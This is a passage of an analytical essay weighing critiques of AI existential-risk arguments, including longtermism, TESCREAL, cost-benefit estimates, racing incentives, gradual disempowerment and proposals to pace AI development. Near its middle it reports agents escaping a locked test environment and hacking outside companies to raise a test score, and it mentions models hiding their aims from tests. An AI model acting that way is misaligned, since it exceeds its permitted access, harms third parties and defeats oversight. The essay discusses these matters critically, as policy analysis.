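Cremer and Kemp blame *technological determinism*, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people decide. Bostrom has conjectured that unless development stops altogether, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability. He and others therefore recommend "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict years ahead which inventions will prove dangerous, and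 they don't see why finely adjusting the speed of many technologies would be easier than banning a few.

History offers some support for the idea that societies can influence which technologies develop. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention prohibiting military use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. Early steam engines were less reliable and efficient than water mills, but Cremer and Kemp say factory owners chose them because they could install them in towns full of poor people who needed work. If so, steam engines suited the people who paid for them, and a different society might have chosen differently.

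AI would be harder to stop than rainmaking, which never had millions of paying customers. But the belief that nobody can stop a technology is a political forecast, and researchers who treat it as a given have left out a policy that might work. This criticism applies less to the field than it once did, since Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to halt the work and even the heads of OpenAI have proposed limits.

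Cremer and Kemp see a deeper problem. Under Bostrom's definition, giving up advanced technology for good is an existential catastrophe, so the only acceptable option left is to develop the dangerous inventions. People who would be content with a long future at today's level of technology avoid this problem, but they still have to explain how humanity would stay at that level for thousands of years.

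### When protection does the damage

Measures meant to prevent a catastrophe can themselves cause one. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom imagined a world in which some easily made technology lets small groups destroy civilisation. One remedy he considered was a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear. State employees would watch the recordings and could send police or drones to stop anyone who seemed to be building a weapon.

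Cremer and Kemp fear that a would-be dictator could use such ideas as an excuse, as happened with Marx, who didn't intend communism to justify brutal dictatorships. Their main precedent is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war helped to justify giving the American president sole power to launch an attack, and greatly expanding official secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the size of the disaster. But governments may use more powers where things are already going badly, so this can't show that the powers caused the deaths.

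Bostrom's defenders say this misreads him. He proposes such surveillance only for a world in which civilisation would otherwise almost certainly perish, and he discusses how a despot might abuse it. Cremer and Kemp respond that the paper appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. A later magazine article told influential readers that changes in policing or global governance might be the only way to stabilise civilisation.

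Cremer and Kemp worry that careless or ambitious readers will take the paper as a plan for today, though a careful reader won't. Strong longtermism makes this worry more serious. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so almost any abuse could seem justified. A longtermist can reply that a permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so by the same calculation we must not risk one. This reply is strong if whoever does the calculation is honest about the chance of tyranny. The people who would wear the tags might prefer an absolute right against them, which is partly why Cremer and Kemp want to democratise decisions about these risks.

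### TESCREAL and moral mathematics

In 2023, Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the name "TESCREAL" for a wider bundle of seven ideologies, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists. The first four are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, related movements whose members expect technology to transform humanity. The other three are the "rationalist" community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays; effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good; and longtermism.

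In 2024, Gebru and Torres published their full argument that these ideologies motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they want to know how AGI became a dominant goal. They trace it to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, whose members hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres see a similar ambition in plans for beings superior to us.

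Transhumanism's roots in eugenics don't make it false, but they matter if the old attitudes survive. Anyone who ranks future beings by their intelligence should be able to say why the same ranking wouldn't apply to people now. Many transhumanists would answer that they want people to choose their own enhancements, whereas eugenicists had people sterilised by force.

Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, notes that people associated with these ideologies don't all hold all the views, and that many who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. These caveats are fair to the individuals, but they make the theory hard to test. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It doesn't predict what someone thinks should happen to AI. Yudkowsky fits the label as well as anyone, but he wants to ban the technology that others in the group are racing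 to build. Gebru and Torres may still be right about what inspired some of the builders, but that doesn't settle whether the machines are dangerous.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns for accountable AI, makes a narrower objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp accept that future people matter and say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to multiplying estimates of AI doom by trillions of lives, because the estimates are personal judgements and the calculation makes the answer look more exact than it is.

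Critics of longtermism also think its mathematics only appears neutral. A longtermist can assign a number to a trillion future lives, but nobody knows what number to assign to dignity or justice. When everything has to be added into one total, values that are hard to quantify tend to be left out. Assigning a negative value to human rights violations doesn't help, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh it.

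Müller and Spielkamp add that the sums may leave out slow routes to disaster. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weakened democracies might fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. They say this is about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, though they admit that researchers would need to test whether longtermists neglect it. A longtermist could accept this point and respond by funding courts and newspapers. The objection about rights is more fundamental, because it would remain even if the forecasts improved.

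### Counting only people alive today

How much of the case for concern would survive if all these critics were right about longtermism? Suppose future people don't matter at all, and a catastrophe in the near future would kill everyone. A measure that cuts its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

lives in expectation. Nobody has to believe in digital minds, a duty to fill the galaxy or the value of creating happy people to think that 8 million lives are worth a lot of effort.

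Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, make this case using cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to road safety and pollution, so a finance ministry could check it. They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people and combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk over the next century. For an American alive today, that means about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

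They then propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and argue that it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. A disaster of this kind kills at least five-ninths of the population, so the cut saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. American transport officials value preventing one death at $7 million or more, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
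3. The benefit may not come until the end of the decade, and discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

That is well above the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, and the calculation excludes lives saved abroad.

Most of the money would go on pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and they don't say how much of the 0.1-point reduction in risk it would deliver. On their figures, $10 billion would be well spent if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, or 0.0015 percentage points. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100. Spread evenly, this is about 0.13% per decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove only a little over 1% of the risk in a decade. Even people who think the risk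 is low could therefore support spending of this size, if they believe the work would reduce the risk by that much.

The table shows how the moral view changes the value of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

| Who counts | People at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive now | 330 million | 330,000 |
| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Everyone, with future people at 1% of the weight and a future of 100,000 years | 88 billion | 88 million |
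| Everyone equally, with ten billion people a century and a 20% risk in each | 50 billion | 50 million |
| Everyone equally, on Bostrom's assumptions | 10 million billion | 10 trillion |

The third row represents someone with no interest in transhumanism, who hopes that eight billion ordinary people will live on Earth for another thousand centuries but cares about each of them only a hundredth as much as about a person today. The fourth represents a total utilitarian who accepts Thorstad's pessimistic assumption. These two disagree deeply about ethics but place similar values on the cut. The cut is worth a great deal in all five rows, which supports the claim that many moral views lead to similar conclusions.

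Moral theories that condemn extinction can justify very different sacrifices to prevent it. If only people alive now count, delaying AI to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worthwhile only if fewer than 8 million people died because medical advances came later. On Bostrom's assumptions, the delay would be worthwhile even if billions died. Cremer and Kemp likewise accept that many moral theories condemn extinction, but deny that this amounts to a case for strong longtermism.

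Shulman and Thornley agree, although they have worked within the longtermist community. They say that the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, pay scientists large salaries not to work on risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would soon remove that government. Cost-benefit analysis limits how much a government should spend. By their conservative figures, the United States shouldn't spend $1 trillion of its own money to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, though a group of countries could sensibly share the bill. For measures that mainly help the far future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, they suggest that longtermists persuade the public to pay.

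They also claim that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist one. This is plausible if cheap measures can remove most of the avoidable danger. If the only effective measure against AI catastrophe were a worldwide halt lasting decades, the two policies could reduce risk by very different amounts.

The reply therefore shows that concern about AI catastrophe doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, transhumanism or longtermism, though it doesn't remove the need for moral theory. Cost-benefit analysts still add up lives and trade them against money, which is what Müller and Spielkamp object to. Someone who believes in rights can reach a similar concern, because a company that recklessly kills people wrongs them whatever the total costs and benefits. But that person may demand that the company stop without first asking, as the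 analyst would, how much stopping would cost.

### Whose sum is it?

American agencies estimate the value of a life mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Poor people can't afford to turn down dangerous work as easily as rich people can, so a world government that used the same method country by country would value a life in Malawi far below one in Switzerland. It could use a single figure for everyone instead, but wage studies wouldn't give it a reason to. A philosopher who asks only how much would be lost may overlook the choice already made about how to measure the loss.

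A company can also weigh the risks and benefits itself. Anthropic believes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", and the company chose which benefits to include. An executive who counted 10¹⁶ future lives and thought the firm was slightly more careful than its rivals could justify almost any risk that kept the firm in the lead.

The probabilities may deserve even less trust than the values. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and suggesting that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but we can't check the claim by observing those worlds. Cremer and Kemp object that such numbers make personal hunches look objective.

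An estimate can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a government is considering a crash programme of alignment research. Its advisers think there is a 55% chance that the programme will lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a 45% chance that it will raise the risk by the same amount by speeding up AI, as Nielsen fears. On average, they expect it to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which would save 800,000 of the people alive today. Advisers who reversed the two chances would expect the programme to kill 800,000. If both groups used Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, each total would become a trillion. It would then matter far more which group was right, but the larger figure would provide no evidence for either estimate.

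## What does the political view explain, and what does it leave out?

How companies and governments respond to alignment research partly determines whether it makes people safer or only speeds up AI development. Writers who take the political view study those responses. They make three claims that need different evidence: that competition pushes even careful people into dangerous choices, that people could gradually lose control of their institutions without any machine rebelling, and that talk of catastrophe gives power to whoever defines the danger.

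### Racing

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision software, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

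Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use this crash to explain structural risk. They argue that people who sort AI dangers into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, such as a faulty program or a malicious user. A structural analysis examines what made the dangerous choice attractive. One test is to imagine replacing a single person with someone more careful. If the risk would stay about the same, changing the situation is more useful than changing the person.

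Technology can also make a situation more dangerous while working exactly as intended. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War. Because train schedules interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so even a defensive government had little time to wait. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. If one country could use it to track another's missile submarines, the other might fear losing them in a surprise attack and so escalate first in a crisis. The fighting itself might not involve AI. Historians still dispute how important the railways were, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario is.

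Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma, a standard idea from game theory, to AI companies. In this dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning a market worth 100. If only one cuts its safety tests, its chance of winning rises to 90% and its rival's falls to 10%. If both cut them, their chances stay equal. Each company that cuts its tests also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 500. The table shows each company's expected result, with company A's first.

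| | B tests fully | B cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 50, 50 | −15, 65 |
| **A cuts its tests** | 65, −15 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 15 by cutting its tests. B is in the same position, so both cut them and end up with 0 instead of 50. A fine of 20 for cutting tests would make both companies test fully.

The companies' choices also depend on how dangerous they believe the technology is. Cutting tests gains a company 40 in expected sales but raises the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points. A company would test fully, even if its rival didn't, if it put its own loss in a disaster above 800 or thought that cutting tests raised the chance by more than 8 points. Two executives who both expected the race to kill them would have no dilemma, because each would want to stop racing whatever the other did. Better evidence of danger can therefore weaken a race, and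 false reassurance can start one. But the table includes only the companies' own losses, so a choice that makes commercial sense for them could still be terrible for everyone else.

Structural explanations can make it too easy to excuse people. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objects to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse. He doesn't think "accident" is the right word for the result when a developer negligently gambles with other people's lives, though the developer intends no harm. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, but that "structural" suggests nobody in particular did wrong. Responsibility and incentives can both matter. A court could hold Uber's engineers responsible for switching off the brake, and a regulator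 could change the rules that made doing so tempting.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of how people could lose power gradually. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems would stop working without them. In the United States, for example, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

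Their argument about governments goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes able to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people.
2. Companies that keep human workers lose business to companies that replace them.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and governments get most of their tax from AI profits.
4. Governments no longer need an educated and productive population to pay their bills.
5. AI takes over much of the work of police, soldiers and officials. Fewer people are then in a position to refuse an order, and governments can stop protests before they grow.
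6. Citizens may still vote, but a government can ignore them at little cost, and they have no realistic way to recover their influence.

Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60, and the government taxes all income at 25%. It collects 15 from workers and 10 from the owners of capital. AI then doubles national income to 200 while wages fall to 20. The government now collects 5 from workers and 45 from capital. A strike by every worker would have cost the government at least 60% of its revenue before the change, but might cost it only 10% afterwards.

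It would also have twice as much money, so it could afford to treat its citizens well. Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people may live comfortably but have less and less say. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

The main precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for a tax on AI before governments lose the incentive to pass one. It claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because their governments provide for citizens without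 giving them much power. Norway is a counterexample. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil.

The fourth step also depends on the fifth. People can lose economic value without losing political influence. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes matter only while somebody enforces the result, which human judges, officials and soldiers do for now. If so, a country might avoid disempowerment by keeping people in charge of its courts and security forces even after AI takes over most other work. But a rival country with faster, automated forces might gain a military advantage.

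People could start to lose influence before AI works independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with people who use AI assistants. If the assistants distort the values in their users' work, and those users win because they are more efficient, a growing share of important work will express values that people working alone wouldn't have chosen.

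Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario has a more violent ending. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens closely. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. A healthier society might have recovered from the attack, but years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

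Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. But the world recovered from Covid-19, partly because scientists and manufacturers in many countries could work together on vaccines. Interconnection can therefore help recovery as well as spread harm, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger in her scenario. She recommends simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

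The remedies for sudden and gradual catastrophes could conflict. Kasirzadeh thinks the danger of a sudden takeover calls for centralised control, like the international system for nuclear weapons, while accumulating harms call for many bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find. She wants to combine the two approaches. But a central agency with its own AI police might prevent a takeover while leaving citizens with less power over the state.

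### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks that both gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He points out that their feedback loops only make matters worse, with each harm leading to the next and nobody organising effective opposition. In real societies people also fight back, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may cause it to fail. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might force a government to restrict it by striking while they are still employed.

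This is a good criticism of any forecast that only extends current trends, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that people who refused to use AI would lose out to those who accepted it. Resistance may be more likely to succeed if it starts early, since a strike is more powerful while employers still need workers.

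Resistance could bring its own dangers. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives. He thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these upheavals as well as from advanced AI itself.

People also have to decide how much loss of influence would be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. But it acknowledges that assessors must judge which kinds of influence matter, and that the scale doesn't show who has the influence. A world run by ten billionaires could get the same score as one in which everyone had a little influence.

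### Who gains power from talk of risk?

Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision, adopted by institutions, of a desirable future that technology will help bring about. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three such visions through one text each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, fears extinction and wants governments to be able to switch off the development of superintelligence worldwide. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that technology can solve every material problem and that regulators get in the way. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities, who should be able to refuse harmful systems.

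Each vision would give power to different people. MIRI's would strengthen international bodies and their technical advisers, Andreessen's would favour entrepreneurs, and DAIR's would favour community groups. The choice of vision also affects what the law covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which directed officials towards the largest models. A small program that wrongly denied thousands of people welfare payments would fall far below it.

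Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt each text's own radical remedy. Such a conditional warning isn't fatalism, and it may be right, as when a doctor says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics. One text also can't represent a whole movement, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they haven't traced how these ideas reach policymakers. Their comparison is more useful for seeing who would gain power under each vision than for judging which forecast is true.

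The belief that everything depends on one decisive moment is also dangerous because it can make courts and parliaments seem too slow. Scholars of international relations say that leaders "securitise" an issue when they present it as a threat to survival so that people will accept exceptional measures. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress authorised military force against those responsible. Two decades later, presidents were still using that authority, including against groups that hadn't existed in 2001.

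The amount of emergency power needed to halt AI depends partly on the technology. As long as training the most capable models takes an enormous data centre, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of buildings. If new methods let people train equally dangerous models on a few ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people. Someone who fears a surveillance state might therefore prefer modest controls now to drastic ones later. A legislature can also give emergency powers an expiry date and let courts review their use. Refusing to recognise a real emergency has political effects too, because it protects whoever benefits from carrying on as before.

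Some critics think this emergency has little scientific support. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed the chips, money, regulation or ownership such systems would depend on. The papers tended to describe AI as an independent agent whose abilities kept growing. Bareis and colleagues also distrust probabilities of doom, which they think make speculation look precise and action seem necessary. They advise policymakers to focus on how people build, own and use AI now.

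Their review supports the complaint that this literature neglects politics. But they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and they admit that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues' paper, which discusses states and markets at length, appeared four months after that search. The details missing from the literature could make catastrophe more or less likely. A shortage of chips might delay dangerous systems, while huge investments might bring them sooner. These omissions are a good reason to trust many papers' forecasts less, but they don't show that the danger is small.

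### Is AI a normal technology?

Social limits are central to the forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. A hospital, for example, can't safely entrust patients to a model as soon as the model passes a medical exam. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to adapt and stay in control.

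They also favour making society more resilient over restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power. Later in 2025 they set out what they had in common with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that if companies soon built and deployed AI able to match people at nearly everything, it would not be a normal technology. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether companies would do so.

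Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, is more dismissive. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". In a summary from Georgia Tech, he says that computer scientists are often poor judges of technology's social and political implications because they focus so much on its mechanisms. He also argues that machines pursue the goals people give them, so a machine that seems to disobey has usually received inconsistent instructions.

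An incident in July 2026 tests both positions. OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

Mueller could fairly say that the agents were pursuing a goal people had given them, but the agents used means their makers never wanted. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of failure. Bareis and colleagues rightly criticise papers that assume AI will become conscious, but a system can be dangerous without consciousness or general intelligence.

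This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because the agents did it during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Caution by hospitals and banks can't protect people from a system that escapes its developer's laboratory. But the incident wasn't a catastrophe, and OpenAI's response fits their expectation that people can learn from failures. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later suggested that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

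The most serious challenge to their view is AI that helps with AI research. An AI company can use its own new model at once, without waiting for a hospital or regulator to approve it. By November 2026, METR was reporting rapid progress in the abilities needed for this work. Slow adoption in the wider economy may still delay job losses, but it protects us much less if the laboratories building the next models are the first to adopt AI widely.

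### Three proposals to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Willison (2026), they were concerned about intense competitive pressure while AI was speeding up its own development. The signers included Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. As Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but weren't asking for one yet.

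This is the structural argument in practice, since the signers were asking a government to help with something their companies couldn't safely do alone. It also supports Jedlička's claim that people react before a catastrophe happens.

Two later proposals went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits.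 It has not become law.

| Proposal | Who would gain power | Technical judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Bodies that coordinate companies and countries | How to measure automated AI research and check that others have slowed it |
| Amodei's proposed law | Government evaluators and regulators | Which training is too risky, and when a model is "much stronger" |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence | Which traits show that a system is close to superintelligence |

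The effect of Amodei's waiting period depends on how quickly companies can build new models. If a company took 180 days to build each model and did nothing during a 75-day wait, each cycle would take 255 days and it would produce models 29% more slowly. If AI had already cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 105 days and slow the company by 71%. In practice, the company could continue some work with older models, so the delay would be smaller. Regulators would also have to judge whether 75 days was enough to find out whether the new model was safe.

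The definition matters even more for a ban. A company can build a dangerous system that lacks the listed precursor traits if the list is too short, while too broad a list would make the ban cover useful software. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. But engineers already use AI to write code for new models, so a law would have to distinguish between a model that corrects a programmer's mistakes, one that runs experiments that people have chosen, and one that decides what to try next.

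According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, an international agreement of this kind requires countries to share a definition of the problem, agree on limits, and have the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can cooperate. That treaty could name the chemicals it restricted, but nobody can specify a superintelligent system that precisely. An AI treaty would therefore need a regularly updated test, and countries would have to trust whoever ran it.

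### Legitimate and still out of control

Many risk researchers support limits on AI but doubt that better politics would be enough, because a legitimate government can still build an AI system it cannot control. Citizens who bear the danger may be more willing to stop than companies that expect the profits, but if citizens choose to go ahead, they will still need engineers to make the AI controllable.

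In the example of the two companies, a fine of 20 led both to complete their safety tests. The fine removes the incentive to cut the tests short, but it doesn't make the tests any better. If the tests can't detect a model that hides its aims, both companies may obey the law and still release a dangerous system.

Risk researchers also point out that showing who gains from a claim doesn't show that it is false. A police chief who warns of rising crime may want a bigger budget, but crime may still be rising, so it makes sense to check the crime figures. If only the police have those figures, the chief's motives matter much more. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so it is reasonable to treat their claims with caution, including claims that the risk is low. Giving outside inspectors access to that evidence could reduce the need to guess at motives.

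The engineers' reply is weakest against gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if every AI system obeys. A government can replace its police with AI only if the AI reliably follows orders. Human officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a perfectly controlled system would refuse only if the government had told it to. To prevent disempowerment, somebody would have to limit what the government can order before it stops depending on people who can refuse.

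## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms or serve the industry?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 10%. Days later the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, "even at a cost", in the words of *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Many writers on the left and an adviser to President Trump were suspicious of the warnings.

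Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. They often add that it helps AI companies by making their products look powerful and by encouraging rules that keep competitors out. *AI and the falling sky*, a peer-reviewed paper, argues that such talk is a distraction and also objects to the conflict of interest when technology leaders lead public debates on ethics. But either charge could be true without the other. A professor with no financial stake could sincerely warn of extinction and still take up time a parliament would have spent on present harms, while a company could use the same warning to promote its products without making people any less worried about their jobs.

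### What extinction headlines do to readers

If worry about extinction crowds out other worries, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

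Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The third experiment repeated questions from the first two.

| Question | Scale | First result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause existential harms? | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
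| Could AI cause immediate harms? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are immediate harms? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much would immediate harms matter? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of these would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck even if all were false, so they also report results under a stricter standard that accounts for this. Only the two effects in the top row and the +0.18 below them are clear by that standard. The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more convinced that AI could do harm now. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

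Only the −0.42 result fits the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, and it narrowly missed the stricter standard. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, so the third can't rule out that British readers react differently.

The experiments also tested a mild form of the charge. Five headlines are very little compared with months of news coverage, and survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, whereas a finance minister can't give every programme more money. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that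 the finding doesn't settle how such discussion affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### Laws and money

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the clearest account of how institutions might become distracted. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders must choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. Richards and colleagues add that a rule written for one danger can worsen another. Restrictions on publishing AI models might help prevent a rogue system, but they could make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies. That conflict would remain even if legislators had unlimited time.

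It is hard to tell if any of this has happened, partly because people can measure distraction in different ways. Suppose that funders spend $100 million a year on AI's harms, $80 million of it on present ones. Warnings of extinction then make the news, and the total rises to $150 million, of which $90 million goes to present harms. Present harms now get more money but a smaller share, 60% instead of 80%. If the total would have risen to $120 million without the warnings, with the shares unchanged, present harms would have received $96 million, so they have lost $6 million. This last comparison is the one that matters, but nobody can observe what funders would have spent without the warnings.

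In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little support for the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. They relied partly on a review that Grunewald wrote in late 2023, a few months after the warnings first became front-page news. Internet searches for researchers and organisations that work on present harms had mostly held steady or grown. In August, the Ford Foundation had given one of those organisations, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million, its largest grant to the group so far. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as the largest models. Grunewald thought each piece of evidence weak on its own, and some of it came too early to show much, since foundations can take months to decide on a grant. There was also some evidence for the claim, as three of the four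 round tables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to extinction.
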